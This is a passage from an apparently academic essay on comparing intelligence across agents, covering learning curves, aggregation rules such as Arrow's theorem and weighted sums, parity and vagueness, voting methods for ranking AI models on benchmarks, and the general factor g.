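*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) proposes a measure that does not depend on when it is taken. An idealised agent spends eternity inventing notations for larger and larger infinite numbers, and is scored by how far it gets. Alexander concedes that one agent may be more intelligent than another in some ways and less in others, and compares the measure to an IQ score, which also puts everyone in a single order. Neither measure helps someone choose between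 two agents for a year's work.

### Children and adults

Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. This question is partly about age and partly about how much time each is given to learn. A child learns fast but makes mistakes, including mistakes in reasoning, that an adult would avoid.

Legg and Hutter think people disagree here because they have different time scales in mind. If an agent must deal with a problem immediately, success depends mostly on experience. If it has unlimited time, it may not need much intelligence, because trying a vast number of possible solutions might eventually work. They conclude that an intelligent agent is one that learns about as fast as the problem allows.

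This rules out both extremes but doesn't settle which agent ranks higher. An adult may pick up a new card game faster than a child because she already knows twenty others. We could call her advantage either a superior ability to learn card games or experience.

IQ tests avoid the question by comparing people with others of their own age. Testers originally divided a child's mental age by their actual age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Modern tests also score people against their own age group. A ten-year-old and a forty-year-old can therefore both have an IQ of 100, even though the adult can solve many more problems.

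Most standard tests are *static*: they measure what someone can do at the time of the test, so a fast learner with little schooling may do badly. In a *dynamic* test, the tester sets a series of problems, gives feedback after each one and watches how the person adapts. Such tests cost more and leave more room for the tester's bias, though Legg and Hutter expect that a computer could run them when the subject is a machine. Dynamic tests measure learning more directly, but the ranking may still depend on how many problems the tester sets, because a person who leads after five problems may have fallen behind after fifty.

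### Speed and the anytime test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe designed a test for any agent, however slow or fast, that an examiner could stop at any moment and still get an estimate of the agent's intelligence. They call it an *anytime test*, and they had to decide how it should treat speed.

Psychologists usually separate tests of speed from tests of potential, and treat intelligence tests as tests of potential because a dull person would fail many hard problems even with unlimited time. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe agree that this is probably true but doubt that speed and intelligence are independent. Systems that give a reasonable answer quickly and improve it if they have longer seem more adaptable than systems that produce nothing good for a long time. Ignoring time would also make intelligent machines look too easy to build, since a program could search through every possible answer.

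The test begins with very simple environments and tiny time slots, such as a microsecond, in which the agent can act. Each new slot is 50% longer than the last. The environments become more complex when the agent earns positive rewards and simpler when it earns negative ones. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and an agent acting at random has an expected reward of 0. The final score is the average over all the environments the agent has met.

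Hernández-Orallo and Dowe write that speed matters most when the test is short, but their settings imply that it keeps mattering for a long time. The slots start at a microsecond and don't reach a second until the 36th environment. A ten-minute test covers about 48 environments, so a person who needs a second for each move can act only in the last 13. Even with perfect rewards in all 13, the person would score about 0.27. After a day, the person's maximum would be only about 0.42, while a program fast enough to act from the beginning could in principle get close to 1. An examiner who knows roughly how fast the agent is may start with longer slots, but then the score depends partly on that choice.

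In *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, Insa Cabrera (2011) gave one of the same project's early prototypes to human volunteers and to *Q-learning*, a standard program that estimates how much reward each action will bring in each situation. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, report that people did no better than a simple Q-learner in the project's experiments. They suspect that the environments were built on simple random patterns, which suit algorithms. If so, the result is weak evidence that people and Q-learning are equally intelligent, and it may be due more to the field than to the time allowed.

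### An experiment with shorter episodes

Legg and Veness built a practical version of universal intelligence, an agent's weighted score over all computable environments, and used it to see how agents perform with less time to learn. They generated random programs in a toy programming language and used each one as an environment. They also ran each program with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero on average.

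The simplest learner tracked the average reward for each action and ignored everything else it observed. Three others were versions of Q-learning. The most elaborate was MC-AIXI, which approximates the theoretical agent AIXI by building a model of its environment and simulating possible futures.

When each episode lasted 100,000 steps, MC-AIXI scored highest, the three Q-learners came next and the simplest learner was last. In shorter episodes, all the scores fell. The Q-learners and the simplest learner stayed in the same order, but MC-AIXI no longer ranked first. Legg and Veness concluded that its complex model learned slowly but was the most powerful in the end. They tried to modify MC-AIXI to do equally well in short episodes, but failed. Discounting later rewards gave results consistent with those from shorter episodes, as the calculation for Steady and Learner would suggest.

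The ranking does reverse over time, since the agent that is strongest in the long run trails early. The order of the other four is stable, but three of them are closely related and learn in much the same way, which weakens this as evidence that reversals are rare. Legg and Veness note that 100,000 steps may have been too few for some of the more complicated agents to reach their best performance, so the order might change again in a longer test.

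### Learning curves that cross

A *learning curve* shows how well an agent performs after different amounts of experience. For a program that sorts things into categories, experience is usually measured by the number of labelled examples it was trained on. When two programs' curves cross, their ranking reverses.

A well-known case compares two ways of sorting email into spam and ordinary mail. *Naive Bayes* counts how often each word occurs in each kind of mail and treats every word as a separate piece of evidence. *Logistic regression* gives each word a weight and adjusts all the weights together until they separate the examples as well as possible.

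Suppose "Las" and "Vegas" always appear together, and the pair is three times as common in spam as in other email. Seeing the pair should multiply the odds of spam by three, but naive Bayes treats the words as independent evidence and multiplies the odds by nine. More examples won't fix this error, because it comes from the independence assumption. Logistic regression can learn to count the pair once, but it needs more examples to set its weights well. With only a few, it can give weight to coincidences.

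Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, compared logistic regression with naive Bayes in theory and in repeated experiments. They found that logistic regression has the lower error rate in the long run, but naive Bayes may approach its own, higher final error rate much faster. Naive Bayes is then the better choice with little training data, and logistic regression with a lot. This reversal doesn't always occur, and Xue and Titterington, in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, questioned how reliably it appears after running further experiments and simulations.

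How often learning curves cross depends on the methods compared. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, recorded learning curves for more than twenty classification methods on up to 265 data sets. They picked five methods whose curves often cross and five whose curves rarely do, and ran a selection procedure called *successive halving* within each group. It starts every method on a small amount of data, drops the worst performers, gives the rest more data and repeats. Among methods whose curves rarely cross, it almost always chose the best or the runner-up. It did so less often among methods whose curves often cross, because it had already dropped some that do well only with more data.

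A program can also get worse when it is given more data. On 72 carefully selected data sets, Yan and colleagues found that about 11 percent of the learning curves had a point where error rose significantly with more data. Some of these programs improve again as the data keeps growing. The error rate of *linear discriminant analysis*, for example, often spikes when the number of training examples is close to the number of features that describe each example. An examiner who tested it at that point would rank it too low, and would get a different order with less data or more.

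Yan and colleagues report that existing formulas for predicting a crossing by extending the early part of each curve often fail to beat the simple rule of choosing whichever method was ahead at the last measurement. So even when a later reversal is plausible, early results may not show which trailing agent will come out ahead.

### Is intelligence the efficiency of learning?

Chollet would say that all these totals measure the wrong thing, because practice or built-in knowledge can produce a high score. He defines the intelligence of a system as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". This efficiency is relative to what the system knew at the start, how much experience it has had and how far the new tasks differ from that experience.

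Ordinary usage gives this definition some support. Chen notes that people tend to call a child gifted for learning fast, not for knowing many facts. The definition also removes the advantage of a head start. If Steady spent four extra days practising, an examiner following Chollet would count those days as experience and expect more skill in return. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* describes this approach as comparing how efficiently systems use data, not the highest level they reach. A company therefore can't easily win the comparison by training its model on more examples.

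The definition works poorly for agents that have finished learning. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) defines a related quantity, efficiency, as the useful structure a system gains divided by the energy it uses up while learning. Once a trained system stops learning, its gain and efficiency are zero, but that doesn't make its intelligence zero. The paper therefore treats efficiency as a flow and separately measures what the system has already acquired. Steady's daily score in field 1 never rises, so its efficiency in the table is zero throughout, however fast it learned the field before day 1. To find out how fast that was, an examiner would need earlier records or have to give Steady a new field to learn.

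Rankings by Chollet's measure can also reverse over time. For example, a third agent might start with the same knowledge as Learner and practise equally, but score 2 points on day 1 of field 1 and 10 on every day after that. After one day of practice, the third agent has raised its daily score by 8 points and Learner by 2, so the third agent is more efficient. By day 5, both score 10 a day, so they are equally efficient. By day 10, Learner has gained 18 points in nine days of practice and the third agent still only 8, so Learner is more efficient. The ranking by total score reverses later, after a tie at 72 on day 8, so measuring efficiency makes the reversal happen earlier but doesn't prevent it.

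If we rank agents by how soon they reach a target level instead of by their performance over a fixed period, the ranking still depends on the target we choose. The third agent reaches 8 points a day on day 2, while Learner reaches it on day 4. But Learner reaches 12 points a day on day 6, and the third agent never does.

The example also shows that totals measure learning better than Chollet's objection suggests when the agents start equal and the field is new to both. A total then adds up the whole learning curve, so an agent gets credit for improving early as well as for reaching a high final score. Legg and Hutter's measure works this way, since it scores an agent while the agent is still discovering what earns reward in each environment. The objection is stronger against totals from a field that one agent already knew.

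Anyone who measures efficiency also has to choose a unit of experience, such as photographs or minutes. Suppose a person learns to recognise a rare bird from 20 photographs, at one a minute, and a program reaches the same accuracy from 2,000 photographs, at 100 a second. The person needed a hundredth as many photographs, but took 20 minutes, while the program took 20 seconds. The person is the more efficient learner if photographs are scarce, but the program is more efficient if there are plenty of photographs and only five minutes to learn from them.

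## What "more intelligent overall" can mean

After day 10, Steady has 60 points in field 1 and 30 in field 2, while Learner has 110 and 10. Two examiners who agree on these scores, the choice of fields and the date can still disagree about which agent is more intelligent overall, because they combine the scores differently.

Many ordinary comparisons have this structure. Whether Suzy is healthier than Bill depends on her heart, her joints and her freedom from disease, and she may do better than Bill in one respect and worse in another. In *Multidimensional Adjectives*, D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023) call an adjective *multidimensional* if its application depends on several underlying respects, or *dimensions*, and they treat "intelligent" as one such adjective. Once an examiner has chosen a list of fields, those fields are the dimensions.

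An *aggregation rule* combines the results in the separate dimensions into one overall ranking. The conversational context excludes some rules, and D'Ambrosio and Hedden call the rest *admissible*. At a translation agency, for example, a rule that counts only chess would be inadmissible. "Steady is more intelligent than Learner" is determinately true if Steady ranks above Learner under every admissible rule, and determinately false if Steady ranks above Learner under none. If the admissible rules disagree, the sentence is neither. So "more intelligent overall" is precise if exactly one rule is admissible and vague if several are. If no rule is admissible, the phrase is incoherent, and we can only say that one agent is more intelligent in some respect. D'Ambrosio and Hedden tentatively think that most multidimensional comparisons are vague.

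A rule might also weight fields differently for different kinds of agents. D'Ambrosio and Hedden suggest that agility could matter less to the athleticism of a horse than to that of a basketball player. Someone might similarly give arithmetic less weight for a program than for a person, because arithmetic is easy for computers. A person and a program with identical scores in every field could then differ in overall intelligence. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, suspect instead that when weights seem to change from case to case, the list of dimensions is incomplete. On their view, an examiner who rates the program lower should name the missing dimension, perhaps the amount of practice each agent needed, and score both agents on it.

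### Arrow's theorem

A cautious examiner might avoid weights altogether and count the fields in which each agent leads. Suppose three agents, A, B and C, finish in these orders:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field 1 | A | B | C |
| Field 2 | B | C | A |
| Field 3 | C | A | B |

Among three agents compared in three fields, A beats B in fields 1 and 3, B beats C in fields 1 and 2, and C beats A in fields 2 and 3. If the agent that wins more fields counts as more intelligent, then A is more intelligent than B, B than C, and C than A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785, with voters in place of fields.

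In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that any rule that solves the problem must give up something else. Arrow was also writing about voters. D'Ambrosio and Hedden adapt his theorem to dimensions, and their version has six conditions.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Order only | The rule uses the order of the agents in each field. It ignores the size of the gaps and doesn't compare amounts in one field with amounts in another. |
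| Weak ordering | The rule can compare any two agents. If A is at least as intelligent as B, and B as C, then A is at least as intelligent as C. |
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for every possible pattern of scores. |
| Weak Pareto | An agent that leads another in every field ranks above it overall. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of A and B depends only on how A and B score, whatever C does. |
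| Non-dictatorship | There is no field whose leader always ranks higher overall, whatever happens in the other fields. |

With three or more agents and a finite number of fields, no rule meets all six.

The circle shows why. Suppose fields 1 and 3 together are enough to put A above B, even though B leads A in field 2. If C ranks above B, field 3 has outweighed the other two, because B leads C in both of them. If C ranks no higher than B, then C ranks below A, and field 1 has outweighed the other two, because C leads A in both. Either way, one field has outweighed all the others on one pair of agents, and the full proof shows that a field with this power over one pair has it over every pair, which makes it a dictator.

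D'Ambrosio and Hedden doubt that all six conditions govern words like "intelligent", because people seem to use such words successfully. Their success is only moderate evidence, because in many everyday comparisons of intelligence one agent leads in nearly every field, and almost any rule ranks the two correctly.

### Ways out and what they cost

Counting fields, or *majority rule*, meets the other conditions but allows circles. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, among rules that use only the order of the agents and work for every pattern, it is the only one that treats all agents alike, treats all fields alike and breaks a tie whenever one field shifts in an agent's favour. D'Ambrosio and Hedden reply that treating voters alike is a matter of fairness, but that nobody owes fairness to a field, and some fields may matter more than others. Circles also make the result of a knockout contest depend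 on who meets first. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. C wins the contest if A and B meet first, A wins if B and C meet first, and B wins if C and A meet first.

An examiner who wants to avoid circular rankings can call one agent more intelligent than another only when the first dominates the second. This leaves many pairs unranked. On day 10 the rule does not rank Steady and Learner, and it still would not if Learner had a million points in field 1. D'Ambrosio and Hedden doubt that our comparisons have gaps this large.

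They see more promise in using more information than the agents' rankings. If the gaps between agents in each field are meaningful, and the examiner can compare gaps across fields, then a weighted sum can meet all of Arrow's other conditions. With equal weights, Learner leads on day 10 by 120 to 90. But suppose the examiner switches to smaller units in field 2, which multiplies every score there by five. Steady now has 150 points in field 2 and Learner has 50, so Steady leads overall by 210 to 160, although neither agent's performance has changed.

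More generally, let field 1 have weight w and field 2 have weight 1 − w. Learner leads if 110w + 10(1 − w) is greater than 60w + 30(1 − w). This simplifies to 50w > 20(1 − w), or w > 2/7. Equal weights set w to 1/2, which is above that threshold, while the smaller units have the same effect as setting w to 1/6, which is below it. Weighting by simplicity, as Legg and Hutter do, is one way to choose w.

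Multiplying the scores removes the problem with units. Steady's product is 60 × 30 = 1,800 and Learner's is 110 × 10 = 1,100. Switching to the smaller units multiplies both products by five, so Steady still leads. A product depends on proportions, and Steady has three times Learner's total in field 2, while Learner has less than twice Steady's in field 1.

Products leave the weights open too. D'Ambrosio and Hedden cite a proof by Kai-Yuen Tsui and John Weymark about fields that have a true zero but no common unit. Under conditions like Arrow's, and if small changes in scores never cause sudden jumps in the ranking, the rule has to be a product in which each score is raised to some power. The powers act as weights. If the examiner squares the field 1 totals, Learner leads by 121,000 to 108,000. A zero in any field also makes the overall score zero, so a program that beats the world chess champion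 but can't translate a word scores the same as a program that can do neither. And if scores can be negative, no rule meets all of these conditions without letting one field dictate the overall ranking.

The linguist Galit Sassoon has tentatively proposed a different rule for "intelligent", which sets a threshold in each dimension. One agent is at least as intelligent as another if it reaches at least as many thresholds. D'Ambrosio and Hedden object that this can rank two agents equal even when one scores higher in every dimension. On day 3, Steady had 18 points in field 1 and 9 in field 2, while Learner had 12 and 3. With thresholds of 10 in field 1 and 3 in field 2, both agents reach both thresholds, so the rule ranks them equal even though Steady dominates.

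One could also stop requiring that a rule work for every pattern of scores. D'Ambrosio and Hedden note that someone with extremely high verbal intelligence is quite unlikely to have extremely poor spatial reasoning, so we may not mind if a rule doesn't work for such a person. People who score high on one mental test tend to score high on others, a pattern psychologists summarise with the general factor, g.

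This reassurance is much weaker for AI systems, because engineers can build a system for only one field, as IBM did with Deep Blue. A rule for comparing people with AI systems therefore has to handle ability profiles that are unlikely in any person.

Even among people, ruling out extreme profiles would not prevent circles. Suppose A scores 52, 50 and 51 in the three fields, B scores 51, 52 and 50, and C scores 50, 51 and 52. If everyone else scores between 10 and 40, and people who do well in one field do well in the others, the correlations between the fields will be high. All three agents are good all-rounders, yet they finish in the same orders that produced the circle. A circle can arise among close rivals when their small leads fall in different fields. D'Ambrosio and Hedden also point out that theorems like Arrow's hold under various weaker assumptions about which patterns can occur.

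### Fields with different kinds of scale

Anyone who adds or multiplies scores across fields assumes that all the fields use the same kind of scale, which Hedden and Nebel think is often false. An *ordinal* scale gives only an order, as when a judge ranks ten translations from best to worst. An *interval* scale also shows how large one gap is relative to another, but its zero is arbitrary, as with temperature in Celsius and, roughly, chess ratings. A *ratio* scale, such as winnings in the Two Coins Game, has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense.

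Adding a rank, a chess rating and a sum of money makes little sense. The examiner could reduce everything to ranks, but that discards information and brings back Arrow's problem. The examiner could instead turn each rank into a number, for example by counting the rivals that finished lower, but Hedden and Nebel consider this arbitrary.

A theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya makes the difficulty precise. Suppose the fields fall into at least two groups, each with its own kind of scale, and nobody can compare amounts in one group with amounts in another. Suppose also that the rule for ranking agents overall meets conditions much like Arrow's, and that a sufficiently small change in scores never overturns a lead. Then the overall ranking depends on only one group of fields, and the others aren't used even to break ties.

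Without the requirement about small changes, the examiner could rank the fields by importance and use each one only to break ties in the fields above it. But if chess came first, one extra chess point would outweigh any lead in translation. Hedden and Nebel find such strict priorities implausible for many concepts. They also warn that restricting the patterns of scores may be a "Pyrrhic victory", because a similar theorem holds even for one known set of scores, provided that the agents are varied enough and only their scores count.

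Hedden and Nebel's own solution is to record quantities together with their units. The usual framework records only the numbers. If every figure in a list of lengths doubles, either the objects have doubled in length or somebody has switched from inches to half-inches, and the numbers alone don't show which. The framework therefore requires the ranking to stay the same in both cases. Recording the units removes the reason for that requirement, on which the theorem depends.

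The field 2 totals of 150 and 50 are ambiguous in the same way. If the points have become smaller, an examiner who used to count a field 2 point as equal to a field 1 point should now count it as a fifth of one. The overall totals are again 90 and 120, and Learner still leads. If instead both agents really did five times as much in field 2, Steady's lead there has grown, and Steady can reasonably move ahead overall. The ranking by total reversed earlier because the examiner made the points smaller without adjusting their weight.

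This answers the complaint that weighted sums depend on arbitrary units, but the examiner still has to decide how much a point in field 2 should count. Hedden and Nebel don't defend any particular method of combining dimensions, and they suspect that no single method suits every concept.

### When neither agent seems ahead

Suppose an examiner studies the day 10 record for a long time and concludes that neither Steady nor Learner is more intelligent. The *small-improvement argument*, which Chang (2002) defends and extends in *The Possibility of Parity*, is a reason not to call them equal.

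Suppose an agent called Learner-plus scores 111 in field 1, one point more than Learner, and matches Learner in field 2. Learner-plus is then more intelligent than Learner. If Steady and Learner were exactly equal in intelligence, Learner-plus would also be more intelligent than Steady. But one point hardly seems enough to settle such a difficult comparison. If it isn't enough, Steady and Learner are not equal, and none of the three usual relations (more, less or equally intelligent) holds between them.

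One reply is that the examiner doesn't know enough. Perhaps one agent is ahead, or the two are exactly equal, and nobody can tell. Chang answers with the example of an appointments committee deciding which of two philosophers, Aye and Bea, has shown more talent in her work so far. The members read everything, argue about it and consult experts around the world, and they conclude that neither has shown more talent. Chang says that they have positive evidence for this conclusion and are not simply unable to decide. The members' confidence is some evidence for their conclusion, though they might feel just as confident if there were a difference too fine for them to detect.

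If the problem isn't ignorance, philosophers disagree about what it is. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, follows the philosopher John Broome in picturing such cases as a fixed standard compared with a series of increasingly good rivals. Here the standard is Steady, whose totals stay at 60 in field 1 and 30 in field 2. Learner's total stays at 10 in field 2 but rises in field 1. Steady dominates until Learner's field 1 total passes 60. At some point far above 60, most people would call Learner more intelligent. Between those two points is a zone in which neither agent seems ahead.

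According to the *incompleteness* view, neither agent in this zone is more intelligent and they are not equal, so there is no fact about how they compare overall. The dominance rule gives this result. There is no dominance in either direction between Steady and Learner or between Steady and Learner-plus, so every step of the small-improvement argument is correct.

Others think the zone is a case of *vagueness*, like the range of heights at which a man is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. In *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, Broome (2009) lists "cleverer than" among the comparatives that seem to allow indeterminate cases. In *Incommensurateness is vagueness*, Broome offers two arguments that such cases involve only vagueness, but calls neither conclusive. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, argues that vagueness can explain most of what is puzzling about them.

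Weighted sums show how the vagueness view would work for intelligence. Suppose the admissible weights for field 1 run from 1/6 to 1/2. At a weight of 1/2, Learner ties with Steady when it has 80 points in field 1. At a weight of 1/6, it needs 160 points to tie. So Steady is determinately more intelligent when Learner has fewer than 80 points, and Learner is determinately more intelligent when it has more than 160. At 110 points, Learner ranks higher under some admissible weights and Steady under others, so neither is determinately more intelligent.

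On this view, the small-improvement argument fails because no weight makes all its premises true. If w is above 2/7, Learner is already ahead without the extra point. If w is below 2/7, Steady is ahead of Learner. If w is exactly 2/7, the two agents are equal, so the extra point puts Learner-plus ahead. Each premise looks plausible only because we haven't settled on a weight.

The two views are compatible to some extent. *Incommensurability and vagueness* (Rabinowicz 2009) adds vagueness to a formal model that still allows several kinds of incommensurability. D'Ambrosio and Hedden's framework also allows both. If dominance and some weighted sums are all admissible rules, it is vague whether every pair of agents can be ranked.

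Chang proposes a fourth relation, *parity*. Two things on a par are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal. Chang's example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Chang imagines a line of sculptors from the very bad Talentlessi up to Michelangelo, each slightly better than the last in a single respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi. A small change in one respect can't make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo. If the small-improvement argument has ruled out the usual three relations between Mozart and Michelangelo, some other relation must hold.

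The line from Talentlessi to Michelangelo looks like the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never turns a heap into something else, so a single grain would have to be a heap. Chang acknowledges the resemblance but denies that the cases are borderline. Someone who favours vagueness can still accept the conclusion that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, because every weighted sum compares every pair of agents. They reject the small-improvement argument instead, and Chang needs both arguments to establish parity.

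For agents like Steady and Learner, vagueness seems the best explanation because several weights are reasonable and each gives a complete ranking. If incompleteness or parity is correct, it is false that Learner is more intelligent on day 10. But if the comparison is vague, someone who calls Learner more intelligent that day is using one admissible rule and makes no obvious mistake, as long as they don't claim that everyone who accepts the scores must agree.

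### Voting in tests of AI systems

People who rank AI systems on many tests face the same choices, and some have borrowed methods from voting theory. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) treats each environment as a voter that votes for the agent that earns more reward there. Arrow's theorem applies only when the number of voters is finite, and there are infinitely many environments, so Alexander can use a rule that avoids circular rankings without letting a single environment decide every comparison.

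The rule is a list of sets of environments, called winning blocs. Agent A is more intelligent than agent B if the environments in which A earns more reward form a winning bloc. The empty set is not a winning bloc, and adding environments to a winning bloc always gives another winning bloc. For any division of the environments into two sets, one of the two is a winning bloc. The environments common to any two winning blocs also form a winning bloc. Mathematicians call such a list an *ultrafilter*.

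Comparisons can't form a circle, because the environments common to any two winning blocs must also form a winning bloc. If A beats B throughout one winning bloc and B beats C throughout another, then A beats C in every environment the two blocs share, and so A beats C overall. Majorities lack this property because two of them can share less than a majority. In the earlier circle, A beat B in fields 1 and 3, and B beat C in fields 1 and 2, but they share only field 1. With a finite number of environments, repeatedly taking what winning blocs have in common eventually leaves a single environment that forms a winning bloc by itself, which is Arrow's dictator, but this need not happen with infinitely many.

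Nobody could use this rule to rank real agents. Mathematicians can prove that ultrafilters without a dictator exist, but they can't construct an example. In such an ultrafilter, no finite set of environments is a winning bloc, so the results of any finite number of tests would make no difference to the ranking. The rule also ignores margins, so a lead of 10,000 points in an environment counts the same as a lead of 0.00001.

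The definition also has a strange consequence for teams. A team might copy A if its first observation is an even number and B if it is odd. Alexander proves that this team must be exactly as intelligent as A or exactly as intelligent as B, even if A does well only in the even environments and B only in the odd ones, so that the team dominates both. Alexander wanted a definition simple enough to prove theorems about, and says it isn't really appropriate for human beings because it assumes that agents don't change from one environment to the next.

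With a finite number of tests, any method of combining them into an overall ranking has to give up at least one of Arrow's conditions. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2025) looks for the ranking that disagrees least with the results. It treats each test as a ranking of the agents and counts how many pairs of agents a proposed overall ranking puts in the opposite order. For example, suppose one test gives the order ABC, one gives ACB, two give CAB and one gives BCA. The overall ranking CAB disagrees with these tests on five pairs in total, fewer than any other ranking.

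In that example, C beats A in three of the five tests and beats B in three of the five. An agent that beats each rival in most tests is a *Condorcet winner*. Elo ratings, used in chess and also applied to language models by developers, give each player one number and predict results from the differences. Lanctot and colleagues show that Elo doesn't always put a Condorcet winner first, whereas their method does. But minimising disagreements can't pick a single winner when the results form a perfect circle. In the first example with three fields, ABC, BCA and CAB each disagree with the results on four pairs, so they tie for best.

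Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, replace the single ranking with a set of winners. They assign each model a probability so that a model drawn at random has at least an even chance of beating any rival. If A, B and C beat one another in a perfectly balanced circle, each would get a probability of one third. They applied the method to LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt. The pooled votes selected only Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they divided the votes into four groups by language and made the result for the worst-served group as good as possible, the method selected four models. The pooled result had depended on how many people used each language.

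Circles also occur in ordinary benchmark data. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) examined the results of 23 older language models on questions in 57 subjects, treating metrics such as accuracy, speed and shortness of answers as the voters. In formal logic, the order by accuracy was GPT-4, Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5. By speed it was Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and by shortness it was GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen1.5. These are the same three orders as in the example with A, B and C. The paper searched through combinations of three metrics and found circles in 51 of the 57 subjects. Shortness has little to do with intelligence, so this doesn't show that the models' abilities form circles.

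A common way to avoid circles is to average each model's ranks. This always gives a ranking, but adding a third model can reverse the order of two others. In world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 until Gordienko and colleagues added Llama 2, which was less accurate than either. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered only Claude 3 Opus's speed rank, by one place. GPT-3.5 then ranked higher overall, though neither model's results had changed. Such reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

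According to Gordienko and colleagues, Zhang and Hardt used Arrow's theorem to identify a trade-off between diversity and stability in multi-task benchmarks. If every task ranks the models in the same order, adding another model can't disturb that order, but one task would have given the same ranking. Tasks that rank the models differently provide more information but also make it easier for an irrelevant model to change the overall ranking.

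Disagreement between metrics is harmless if their rankings are *single-peaked*, meaning that the models can be arranged along a line so that each metric's ranking has one high point and falls on either side of it. For example, the line might run from small, fast models to large, accurate ones. Neither end is better overall, so the line isn't a scale of intelligence. With three models, the rankings are single-peaked if at least one model never comes last, because that model can go in the middle. In the circle, every model comes last once, so no arrangement works.

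Gordienko and colleagues compare two versions of GPT-4 (A and B) with GPT-3.5 (C) on the subject of human ageing. From best to worst, the order is BAC by accuracy, CAB by speed and ACB by shortness. Each metric puts a different model first, but none puts A last. Two of the three metrics put A above C, two put C above B and two put A above B, so the majority gives the consistent ranking ACB.

Duncan Black proved in 1948 that this always works with an odd number of voters. If the metrics are arranged by where their top-ranked models fall on the line, the middle metric's top model beats any model to its right, because the middle metric and those to its left form a majority that ranks it higher. The same reasoning applies to models on the left. Removing the winner and repeating the process gives second place, and so on. So if the rankings are single-peaked, majority rule meets all of Arrow's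 conditions except the requirement to work for every pattern of rankings.

Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics. In 1,426 of them, or 41 percent, the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects. That share is inflated because four of the six metrics were slightly different versions of accuracy. Of the 415 combinations that used only those versions, 411 were single-peaked in every subject, compared with 1,015 of the 3,071 that included speed or length. An examiner can therefore make a ranking more consistent by adding near-copies of one metric, but each copy gives that metric another vote.

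Majority rule can give a consistent order, with no circle, even when the rankings fail these tests. With three metrics, one version each of accuracy, speed and length, the rankings were single-peaked in only about 40 percent of individual cases, but majority rule gave a consistent order in 81 percent. On OpenML, a different collection of 80 data sets, only four passed any of the study's tests for this kind of structure, but majority rule gave a consistent order on 40.

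When several judges assess several fields, any procedure that meets conditions like Arrow's will make one field dominant, even if the judges' rankings within each field are single-peaked. List (2002) proved this in *Intradimensional single-peakedness and the multidimensional Arrow problem*. For example, the judges' rankings of chess players might fit along one line and their rankings of translators along another, but they would still have to decide how much chess should count against translation.

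## How far a single scale works for people and for AI systems

An examiner's choice of weights matters less when the same agents lead in most fields, which is roughly true of people. Someone with a large vocabulary will probably also do better than average at picture puzzles and at repeating lists of digits. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between two mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone had the same relative position on both tests, and a correlation of 0 would mean that results on one test didn't help predict results on the other.

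When tests in two fields have a correlation of 0.5, many pairs of people still change order from one test to the other. If scores follow a bell curve, the share of pairs that change order is arccos(r)/π, where r is the correlation. With r at 0.5, this is one pair in three, compared with one in two if the tests were unrelated.

### Where the general factor comes from

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single underlying factor accounts for these correlations. Psychologists call it the *general factor*, or *g*. Each test has a *loading*, which is its correlation with the factor. Multiplying the loadings of two tests should give the correlation between them.

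Suppose vocabulary correlates at 0.56 with picture puzzles and at 0.48 with memory for digits, and puzzles correlate at 0.42 with memory. A single factor with loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for puzzles and 0.6 for memory fits these correlations exactly, because each correlation is the product of two loadings (0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42). Squaring a loading gives the share of that test's variation that the factor accounts for, which is 64, 49 and 36 percent here, or about 50 percent on average. The rest comes from abilities specific to each test and from luck on the day.

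Three loadings can fit almost any three positive correlations, so this example would be poor evidence for g. Ten tests have 45 correlations but only ten loadings, so a good fit is much less likely to occur by chance. In real samples of people, g accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variation according to Ilić and Gignac, while Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives a range of 40 to 60 percent. Krakauer's figure is for the *first principal component*, the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation. Its share is slightly higher than g's because the sum also includes some of the variation specific to each test. If ten tests all correlate at 0.5, g accounts for 50 percent of the variation and the first principal component for 55 percent.

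A single number is informative about people partly because the choice of tests hardly affects it. Krakauer cites research in which separately constructed sets of tests produced general factors that correlated above 0.95. For Steady and Learner, by contrast, a modest change in weights reversed their ranking. In people, the general factor also predicts school results, job performance and health.

Psychologists disagree about what causes the correlations. Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson objected in 1916 that tests would also correlate if each one drew on many small processes and any two tests shared some of them. Others think that abilities help one another to grow, as when a child who reads well picks up more facts, which make the next book easier. On either of these last two accounts, g can still rank people usefully, but it summarises their test results without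 causing them, as a share index summarises share prices.

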